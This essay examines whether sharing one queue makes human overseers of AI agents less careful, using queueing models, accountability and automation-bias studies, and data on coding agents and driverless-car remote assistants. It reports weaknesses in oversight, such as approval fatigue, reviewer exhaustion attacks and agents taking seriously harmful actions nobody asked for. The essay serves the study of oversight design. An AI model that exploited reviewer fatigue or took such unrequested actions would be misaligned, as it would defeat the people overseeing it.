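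Suppose that 10% of help requests are bad and that each check a reviewer makes is right 80% of the time. If the first check flags a request, the probability that it is bad rises to 31%. A second flag would raise that to 64%, while an all-clear would return it to 10%. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a reviewer with nobody waiting has good reason to check again, because the result could change the decision. When the line is long, it may be better to approve the request at once, even though the only check flagged it. Alizamir and colleagues find that a diagnosis that contradicts the test results can be the right decision, but only because others are waiting. If approving a bad request does far more harm than refusing a good one, the hurried reviewer should refuse it instead.

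A higher error rate at busy times therefore does not prove negligence, because the reviewer may be sensibly giving up some accuracy on this request to reach the ones behind it sooner. However, people do not seem to make this trade well. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, by Kremer and de Véricourt, tested a similar model in the laboratory. Participants stopped testing too early when few cases were waiting and too late when many were. As a result, they made more errors and caused more congestion than they would have by following the best rule.

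These models explain how a long line can reduce care, but they do not compare pooled and dedicated queues. If pooling shortens the line, reviewers should have more time to check. Pooling could still reduce care by changing what reviewers gain from working fast.

### Bonuses that make a pool hurry

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services*, study this possibility in a model of two human agents, such as call-centre workers. The agents earn bonuses both for satisfying customers and for serving more of them. Each agent chooses a speed μ, the number of customers the agent can serve per unit of time, to maximise

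customers served × (V − αμ − cW − e/μ)

V is the most value a customer could get from the service if the agent took unlimited time, αμ is the value lost by hurrying, and cW is the cost of the customer's wait. These three terms together give the customer's satisfaction, which the agent receives as a bonus. The last term, e/μ, is the agent's effort, which grows with the time spent on each customer.

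With dedicated queues, an agent who keeps up with arrivals serves everyone who joins their line. Working faster shortens the wait and saves effort but doesn't bring in more customers. With a pooled queue, the faster agent serves a larger share of the customers. If V is high, the bonus from one more customer outweighs the satisfaction lost by hurrying the others, so each agent speeds up to take customers from their colleague. Because both speed up, neither gains a larger share, and customers get less time.

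The *Online Appendix to “Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services”* gives equations for the pace each agent chooses. Solving them for an invented case shows the size of the effect. In this case, each agent receives an average of one customer every ten minutes, the unit of time is ten minutes, and α, c and e all equal 1. The table gives the resulting service times and the points customers and agents gain from each service.

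| V | Service time, dedicated | Service time, pooled | Customer's gain, dedicated | Customer's gain, pooled | Agent's gain, dedicated | Agent's gain, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 min | 5.5 min | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 min | 4.0 min | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 5.0 min | 2.7 min | 17.5 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 16.0 |

In this example, when V is low, pooling makes agents slower and everyone gains, because an extra customer is worth little and the line is already short. Once V exceeds 6.25, pooling makes agents faster, which lowers the quality of their work. Customers still gain up to a V of about 9.2, because the shorter wait makes up for the hurried service. Above that they lose, and above about 10.1 the agents lose too.

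Wang, Yang and colleagues propose pooling part of the bonuses too. For each customer served, an agent pays a fixed amount into a common fund, which the agents share equally, so taking a customer from a colleague earns less. If V is 20 and the contribution is 15 points, the agents behave as they would if V were 5 and spend 5.5 minutes on each customer. The customer's gain rises to 17.9 points and the agent's to 17.4, both higher than with dedicated queues.

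In this model, customers can tell how good the service was, and the bonus reflects it. An organisation often won't know whether a reviewer was right to approve a request until much later, if ever. If it pays only for the number of answers, the incentive to hurry is even stronger, because a careless answer earns as much as a careful one. Competition for requests would not reduce care among reviewers on a flat wage, who have no reason to compete, or among any reviewers under round-robin assignment.

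### What accountability adds

*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone who can reward or penalize them. A log that names the reviewer of each request makes that person identifiable, but they are accountable only if they expect that someone, such as a supervisor, may open the log and ask for reasons. The supermarket's till records identified every cashier, but as far as we know, nobody asked the cashiers to explain why a customer had taken 90 seconds.

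Accountability also differs from ownership. A reviewer may feel ownership of a request without ever expecting to discuss it with anyone. Another may take a request from a shared queue knowing that an auditor will ask about it the next day. A pooled queue that records who answered each request can therefore make individuals accountable, even though nobody owns the requests still waiting.

Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of the research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability can reduce errors of judgment, leave them unchanged or make them worse. People are most likely to think hard and question their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. This is more likely when the audience cares about accuracy, cares more about how people reached the decision than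 about how things turned out, seems well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

The audience's views matter because people want its approval. Tetlock, in *Accountability*, makes this desire one of the two basic assumptions of his research programme. People who know what the audience thinks can agree with it, which takes little thought. If they do not know, they have to anticipate objections from several sides. A reviewer whose manager complains about every delay already knows that approving will please the manager, so having to report to that manager could lead to more approvals without more checking.

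When reviewers learn of an audit matters, because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. A reviewer who first hears of an audit after approving a request will probably look for reasons why the approval was right. Judging reviewers only on outcomes creates similar pressure to defend a decision. Because a bad approval may cause a visible accident and a needless refusal rarely does, it could also make reviewers refuse anything doubtful, which would reduce bad approvals but increase needless refusals.

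Accountability can help when people make errors because they aren't paying enough attention, but extra effort won't give them knowledge they lack. Lerner and Tetlock also describe experiments in which people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details. Hall (2015) lists further harmful effects from other studies, including increased age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

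In much of this research, laboratory participants answered to a stranger they would never meet again, whereas people at work answer to colleagues and clients whose preferences they know. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. A reviewer with a regular supervisor is in a similar position, so the laboratory results may be too optimistic when applied to overseers.

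### Accountability when a machine gives the advice

An AI agent's help request often includes the agent's own recommendation, which is another obstacle to careful oversight. People tend to rely on automated aids instead of checking for themselves, which is known as *automation bias*. Someone makes an *omission error* when they miss a problem that the aid did not report, such as a side effect that the agent's message leaves out and the reviewer does not look for. Someone makes a *commission error* when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, for example by approving a harmful action because the agent recommended it.

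*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured both kinds in 80 students performing simulated flight tasks. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%.

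In another six events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it, but the aid made them worse in the cases where it failed, which matter most in oversight. None of these students shared a queue, so reviewers can rely too much on an agent for reasons unrelated to pooling.

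In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar simulated flight to test whether accountability reduces such errors. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable for anything. Both measures depended on correct responses, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the same improvement in a reviewer who is accountable only for the number of requests answered.

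The same group did not get this result with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information, and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had also reported results in terms of how accountable people felt.

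Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, the instruction would work better on students, who have less reason to take a simulated flight seriously. But the researchers compared pilots by how accountable they felt only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The students' results are better evidence that accountability can cause people to check more, although the pilots are more like overseers because they have real professional experience.

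Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss in which accountability again improved performance. But Wilkins notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and that its results may not carry over to automation. The experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick does not seem to have been repeated with current AI systems, which, unlike a cockpit aid, give fluent explanations with their recommendations. A reviewer who has to justify an approval could repeat the agent's explanation, unless they are asked what they checked independently.

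## Several people checking the same item

In a pooled queue, several people share the line, but only one handles each item. In *redundant checking*, two or more people examine the same item so that one can catch what another misses. People can relax while a request waits in a pooled queue because nobody owns it yet, but the reviewer who takes it knows that no colleague will check it. With redundant checking, they can relax during the review itself because each can rely on the others. An experiment in which pairs check less carefully is therefore not direct evidence about a pooled queue.

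A help request posted to a group channel starts as the second arrangement, since everyone in the channel can see it, and becomes the first when someone claims it and the others stop looking. Until then, the danger is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less duty to act because others could act instead. This can delay the claim, but it is less clear that it affects the review afterwards.

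A group responds more slowly than one named person only if each member becomes much less likely to act. Suppose a reviewer asked by name opens a request within an hour 80% of the time. Five people in a channel would match that if each had only a 27.5% chance of opening it within the hour, independently of the others. Distance between members may make such a drop more likely. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues in which 140 people in 32 teams brainstormed using group software. Diffusion of responsibility was one factor that helped explain why people loafed more in larger and more dispersed teams.

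### What a second check is worth

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad requests, and their misses are independent, both miss the same bad request only 1% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is also looking, and misses 32%, together they miss 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%. The organisation then pays for two reviews but catches no more bad requests than one careful reviewer would.

How much two people can relax before this happens depends on how good each would be alone:

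| Bad requests one careful reviewer catches | Two equally careful, independent reviewers | Individual rate at which two do no better than one | Fall in individual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 22.5% | 44% |
| 70% | 91% | 45.2% | 35% |
| 90% | 99% | 68.4% | 24% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 9% |

When a task is hard and one person would miss most of the problems, adding a second person helps even if both become much less careful. But a slight drop in care is enough to cancel the benefit if one person would catch nearly everything.

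Adding still more people can make checking less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), cite a calculation by Sagan, who wrote about guarding nuclear facilities. If each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The same pattern appears if a reviewer working alone catches 90% of bad requests and each added colleague lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points. One reviewer misses 10% of bad requests, two together miss 6.3%, three 6.4%, four 9.2% and five 16.8%.

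Even reviewers who make a full effort may miss the same bad requests, because some are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose that half of the 10% that one reviewer misses are so well disguised that every reviewer would miss them. A second reviewer then reduces the misses only to about 5.3%, rather than the 1% expected if the reviewers' errors were independent.

The benefit also depends on whose approval counts. The next table assumes that each reviewer independently misses 10% of bad requests and refuses 2% of good ones.

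| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 2% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 1% | 4% |
| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | 19% | 0.04% |

In the last row, a bad request has two chances to get through. A group channel where the agent may proceed after the first approval therefore provides no double check, however many people are in it. If several people read the request, the channel is less safe than a single reviewer, unless one person's refusal stops the others from approving.

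### Pairs who monitor the same system

Cymek and colleagues measured how often people checked an automated system when someone else was also responsible for it. Thirty-six participants, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant control room. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated process that reported the state of each reaction chamber and proposed an action. To verify a report, a participant had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure.

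Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others believed that a partner behind a partition was monitoring the same process, and that the experimenters would evaluate only the pair's joint performance. Participants had 144 reports to check over 48 minutes. Those working alone fully checked an average of 112.3 (78%), while those with a partner fully checked 84.6 (59%), about a quarter fewer. Those with a partner also checked slightly less as time went on, while those working alone checked slightly more.

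On average, 125 reports were checked by at least one member of a pair. That is 11% more than one person checked alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment had too few participants to rule out a benefit from the second person. If both members had checked independently and as often as people did alone, they would have covered about 137 reports. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the experiment measured effort but not how many faults people caught.

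Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both in two further experiments. People who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Together, the pair did no better than one person. This fits the table above, in which a 24% fall in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of a second checker if one person alone would catch 90% of failures.

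Other participants in the 2018 experiments also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so the pair had an advantage. An earlier study by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), also found that people with a partner checked more if they expected individual feedback. The partner was just as available in either case, so how much people checked depended on whether anyone would look at their individual work, as well as on having a partner.

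Skitka compared 48 two-person crews of students with 48 students working alone in the simulated flight task described in the previous section. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The automated aid failed to announce six events, and participants missed an average of 1.85 of them. It also gave wrong advice six times, and participants followed that advice an average of 3.25 times. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. Two people watching independently, each as well as one person alone, would together have missed only about 0.6 of the six unannounced events.

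Skitka and colleagues later published the comparison as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The researchers recorded the crew's errors but not how often each member looked at the instruments, so the comparison does not show that anyone loafed. The co-pilots may have been busy with the multiplication, or may have noticed a problem but failed to persuade the pilot.

In this experiment, telling participants that they must verify the aid's advice, rather than that they could, did not significantly reduce how much wrong advice they followed. Neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each recommendation. Participants who received an explanation of the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 pieces of wrong advice instead of 3.84, but the explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

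### When two inspectors find more than one

A second check worked much better in the experiment reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). The task resembled reading mammograms, which two radiologists often examine in turn. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. Only 10% of the images contained an E. Each image was blurred except for a small area around the mouse pointer, so the computer could record which parts a person looked at and for how long.

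In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 were first inspectors and 21 were second inspectors. The second inspectors did not see what the first had marked. Neither group of inspectors searched for less time or covered less of the image than people working alone. Together, a first and a second inspector found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person working alone. Two independent people who each found 40% would be expected to find about 64% between them. The pairs exceeded this because their members also found slightly more targets individually, though that difference was not significant. Pairs also made more false alarms, averaging 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

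In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They spent less time searching than the first inspectors did, but found about as many targets and made fewer false alarms. Pairs again found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also describes two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey on quality control in a simulated chemical plant. People who could not see their partner's verdicts did not loaf. When second inspectors received the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and missed more defects, though the pair still found more defects than one person working alone.

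How good the first inspector seems also matters. In a study of people checking documents, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after an unreliable one.

These results show that redundant checking can be worthwhile, and they suggest that the second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer. They do not fully explain why pairs did so poorly in the monitoring experiments, where partners could not see each other's checks either. People in those experiments could also turn to other tasks while their partner monitored. In the image search, people had no other task, and a person working alone missed most of the targets, which left more for a second person to find. Reviewers who answer help requests between other duties are in this respect closer to the people in the control room.

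### When a machine has already looked

A reviewer can also rely on a machine that has already inspected the item. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to find defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected each board and marked the defects, and that they were there to correct its mistakes. The analysis included 42 people, who each examined 320 images in four blocks.

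The robot's marks were right throughout the first three blocks. In the last block, the robot left five of the 24 defects unmarked. People working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, or 85%, while people working with the robot found 3.30, or 66%. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each image and took about the same time, roughly 11 seconds per image by the end. They also gave similar ratings of how hard they worked and how responsible they felt.

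Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager could not have detected the problem from the time logs or by asking the inspectors whether they were trying.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The statistical tests of search time and area searched used only the first three blocks, before the robot missed anything, although average search times remained similar in the fourth. There may also be an explanation other than loafing. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and in the first three blocks, people with the robot never met a defect that it had not already marked.

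The robot was still useful overall. If people left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last block. People working alone found about 19 (80%). As in the simulated flights, the extra misses came where the machine had failed. An AI agent that attaches a recommendation to its help request resembles the robot, because the reviewer is already the second to look.

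### Naming one reviewer at Meta

Software companies review most code changes before using them, and a programmer can often send a change either to a particular colleague or to a whole team. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested whether naming a person speeds up the review at Meta. A change there needs only one reviewer's approval, so a request sent to a team is much like a help request in a group channel, and each member may think that "someone else will probably review this."

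The trial ran in the spring of 2023 with about 12,500 programmers, divided evenly and at random into two groups. When a programmer in the control group chose only a team, the request went to the team as usual. In the other group, the software also assigned an individual, picked at random from the three reviewers Meta's recommendation system ranked highest. The rest of the team could still respond.

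Naming a reviewer reduced the time in review by 11.6% (p < 0.01). Time in review includes waiting and reviewing, but not the time the programmer spends revising the code. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (p = 0.37), so the reduction probably came from shorter waits. One programmer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, so the researchers checked changes that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant delay.

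This is strong evidence that the new procedure was faster, because the assignment was random and the sample was large. It is less certain that diffusion of responsibility was the whole cause. The software named a team member who was likely to know the code or the programmer, and that familiarity might also have made the review faster.

An earlier trial at Meta offers some evidence against this explanation. It tested a better system for recommending reviewers, and covered 82,000 code changes. The chance that one of the top three suggestions actually reviewed the change rose from 59% to 73%, but reviews did not get significantly faster. The trial was a weak test of whether better-matched reviewers are faster, though, because programmers clicked on a suggestion for only about a fifth of the changes.

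In a third trial with 28,000 programmers, the list of suggested reviewers ranked less busy people higher. The workload of the reviewers at the top of the list fell by about 18%, but reviews again did not get faster. Programmers tended to skip a suggested reviewer who had time but lacked the right experience.

None of the trials measured the quality of reviews. Rigby and colleagues tracked viewing time to make sure reviewers were not approving changes without reading them, but they did not count the faults that reviewers caught or those that reached users. They also give no margin of error for viewing time, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed. Even if viewing time stayed the same, the circuit-board experiment suggests that people can look for just as long and notice less. The trial supports naming a reviewer to get an answer sooner, but it does not show whether a named reviewer is more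 careful.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

European law already requires redundant checking in one case. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

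The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule does not apply when an AI agent asks permission to delete a folder or pay an invoice, so it does not require a second reviewer in those cases.

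The rule does not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed its start date of 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification.

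Because both people must confirm the match, the rule guards against acting on a false match but also leads to more true matches being rejected. How well it works will depend on what "separately" means in practice. The Act does not explicitly require the second person to decide without seeing the first one's verdict, and its preamble suggests that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. A log would show that two people had pressed a button, but the second might have done so because the first already had. The image-search and quality-control experiments suggest that hiding the first verdict would make the second check more thorough.

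Even then, the two people's checks would not be fully independent, because both start from the same match the software proposed. If the software picks a stranger who closely resembles the wanted person, both people may make the same mistake, however carefully they look.

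## Does pooling help requests make overseers less careful? The argument premise by premise

Suppose that ten overseers share one queue, and an AI agent asks for permission to delete a database table. The argument that pooling makes the overseers less careful has five premises:

1. While the request is waiting, none of the ten regards it as their own.
2. Whoever opens it can largely choose whether to examine it closely or just glance at it.
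3. Nobody is likely to notice a mere glance, because most requests are harmless and mistakes come to light late.
4. The overseer therefore gives the request less attention than one from a queue of their own.
5. With less attention, overseers approve more bad requests.

Pooling could make overseers less careful even though each request has an owner once someone opens it, because that person is less likely to face the consequences of approving it. An overseer with a dedicated queue will probably hear from the same agent again and have to deal with whatever an earlier approval broke. In a pool of ten, the agent's next request reaches the same person only about one time in ten. The argument assumes only that people review requests slightly less carefully when a colleague will have to deal with any problems.

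As far as we know, nobody has compared overseers who share a queue with overseers who each have their own. The closest evidence comes from software developers who approve the actions of their own coding agents, and from teams who answer help requests from driverless cars. But the developers do not share a queue, and the car companies publish almost nothing about how often their teams are right.

### Requests that belong to nobody

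In Song and colleagues' online experiments, dedicated queues made people feel more ownership of the waiting customers. This supports the first premise, but the participants were not supervising software.

Remote assistance for driverless cars is a working example of a pool. When a car encounters something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who normally gives advice but does not drive the car. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how these teams work. He published their replies, including Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

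Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, sends each request to an available assistant with the right certification. The assistant answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to what Waymo calls a "work assignment pool" in its letter. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of help requests but connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. Neither company describes giving an assistant particular cars to look after.

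Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. Each assistant on duty therefore covers about 43 cars and 34 rides an hour. If all 70 could take any request, a car's next request would reach the same person about once in 70 times. The real chance is somewhat higher, because assistants answer only the kinds of request they are certified for.

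However, overseers have little to feel responsible for when each request takes seconds. If each of Waymo's assistants had a dedicated queue, it would probably be empty most of the time. The premise matters more when requests wait for a while and take minutes to review, as a change to a program might. It also matters more when one agent sends many related requests, because an overseer could feel responsible for the whole task.

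### How much of the effort is a choice

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

If 97% of commands are safe and useful, a careful user will approve about 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They evidently can push back when they think a question deserves it, which suggests that they decide how much attention to give. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that users spot danger better in plans than in commands.

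Some users choose to skip reviews. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Supervision also changes with experience. According to Blockchain News's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic report, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. They seem to stop checking each action and watch for trouble instead. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's reprint of the report, includes Anthropic's caution that some experienced users may just be changing a default setting they dislike. An overseer in a pool can't easily watch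 for trouble in this way, because they see individual requests and not the work in between.

But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval is not always a choice and may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity name *approval fatigue*, in which people get used to prompts and stop examining them, as a core weakness of asking permission for each action.

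Anthropic measured this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear, so the testers who had already answered 50 may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the drop is large, and fatigue is a likely cause.

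Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supports its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not why, and they might have looked harder if they had been working on their own projects.

Sometimes, reading a request more carefully would not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports fell into both groups). One agent asked to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it would authorise whatever code the script contained, so the user would have to open the script to judge it.

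The overseer therefore often chooses between glancing at a request and investigating it for several minutes. Someone with hundreds of requests to answer may not have time to investigate.

### Would anyone notice a careless overseer?

Audits can easily miss carelessness when bad requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 100 is bad and that a supervisor re-examines 100 of an overseer's decisions. If the overseer misses 10% of bad requests, the supervisor has a 90% chance of finding no wrong approvals. If the overseer misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, that chance is still 42%. The supervisor would have to re-examine about 345 of the second overseer's decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong approval.

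This calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises a bad approval on sight. In practice, a deleted file may go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

On the other hand, software can record who made every decision, which makes overseers highly identifiable. The driverless car companies do this, and their letters describe people who examine the records:

| Company | What it records | How it checks assistants |
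|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Every interaction | Measures correctness and handling time. Team leads use sampled cases in monthly coaching, and an assistant who makes a mistake must retrain before returning to live work. |
| Tesla | Every remote action | Team leads judge randomly selected requests and take assistants off duty for coaching if they find a gap in knowledge. |
| May Mobility | Every proposal, and assistants' screens | Managers observe shifts and review individual performance. They can dismiss an assistant for severe or persistent errors. |
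| Motional | Every interaction | Measures successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. |
| Aurora | Each session, under the assistant's user ID | Measures efficiency and performance, and investigates errors. |

Logging who answered a request makes that person accountable only if someone reviews the decisions, as Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility apparently do. Their assistants may be more accountable than a developer working alone, who normally doesn't have to explain to anyone why they approved a command. Motional's published measures are less reassuring, because a quick wrong answer could count as a completed request.

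These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and we can't tell how well the checks work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants help the cars. The companies' letters also don't include the assistants' error rates.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one case in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. The Austin school district included the incident in its reports of Waymo cars passing stopped buses.

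It is unclear why the assistant made this mistake. They may have been careless or had a poor view of the bus. Waymo's software had made similar mistakes. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, US regulators are investigating why most of the violations happened after a software fix, and the Austin district has documented 19 violations. The incident shows that a wrong answer from a pooled assistant can have serious consequences, but it doesn't show that pooling caused the mistake.

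Weak effort is also hard to detect in dedicated queues. An overseer with a personal queue can approve everything unread, and this is just as hard to notice when the requests are harmless. With dedicated queues, people know who approved a request even without a log, but this difference mostly disappears if a pool logs who approved each request.

### Owning the work and approving it anyway

The claim that overseers in a pool put in less effort rests mainly on studies of how fast people did other work, and those studies have conflicting results. None of them found that sharing a queue made anyone's decisions less accurate. People did check less in some experiments on redundant checking, but redundant checking differs from a pooled queue.

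A developer who approves a coding agent's requests usually has full ownership. They set the task, use the files and will have to repair any damage. If ownership were enough to make people careful, developers should rarely approve requests that cause serious harm.

Yet people with a direct stake in the outcome sometimes approve damaging actions. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those in which the user approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This comparison is weaker than an experiment because users chose the mode themselves and an AI model graded the harm, but the 6.3% figure alone shows that such approvals happen.

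Ownership could make developers more careful without making them careful enough, so this does not refute the argument about pooling. Developers might have approved even more harmful actions if the files had belonged to someone else. Anthropic's paid testers reviewed commands in a project that was not theirs, and they missed most of the dangerous ones. But nobody gave the same test to developers working on their own projects, so we can't tell how much the lack of ownership mattered. The testers also worked alone, so their results don't show how sharing a queue affects reviewers.

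Ownership could even make people less careful. A developer wants the agent to finish and may see each prompt as an obstacle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends *role separation*, meaning that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output. It also recommends rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue. These are proposals rather than test results, but they suggest that a pooled reviewer could have an advantage because they have no personal stake in the agent's success.

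An organisation can separate roles without pooling by giving each overseer a dedicated queue of requests from other people's agents. The risk of being too invested is therefore an argument against letting developers review their own agents, but only a weak argument against dedicated queues in general. An overseer who follows one agent for months might also come to want it to succeed, but this is speculative.

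Pooling can help with fatigue by dividing requests more evenly. Suppose, simplifying Anthropic's figures, that an overseer catches 17% of bad requests among the first 50 they answer and 5% after that. Two overseers have dedicated queues, and one receives 80 requests while the other receives 20. If bad requests are spread evenly, the two catch 13.4% of the bad requests. If they share a queue and answer 50 each, they catch 17%.

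The same reasoning applies to an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to exhaust reviewers. If a hostile or faulty agent sent 100 extra requests, a pool of ten reviewers could take ten each, whereas with dedicated queues one person might get them all.

Pooling does not reduce the total number of requests, however. If both overseers are already far past 50, sharing the work makes little difference. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a related point by modeling two systems, one that sends its human reviewer five requests a day and one that sends 500. The second gets more oversight but has the worse outcome, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The model shows that this can happen but does not measure how quickly real people tire.

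People can also feel dispensable because of the machine rather than their colleagues. Waymo states that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers, and all seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An assistant who believes both claims has some reason to think a careless answer will do no harm, whether the queue is shared or dedicated. In the school bus case, however, the car acted on the wrong answer.

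Incentives could make assistants in a pool less careful. Waymo, for example, measures both correctness and handling time. If managers at such a company rewarded speed more than accuracy, assistants might rush to take requests from their colleagues, as the agents do in Wang, Yang and colleagues' model. They would then be less careful because they wanted more work, whereas the loafing argument assumes that they want less.

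### From less attention to more bad approvals

Less attention should lead to more mistakes, but how many depends on how hard the bad requests are to recognise. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people approved or refused an agent's actions as it worked. Each person saw seven actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Together they approved 96 of these 238, or 40%.

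These participants therefore refused 60% of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, possibly because each tester saw one dangerous command, perhaps after dozens of routine ones, and people miss more when targets are rare. But the tasks and participants also differed, and neither experiment measured how closely people read the prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session is better evidence that attention matters, because it comes from a single experiment.

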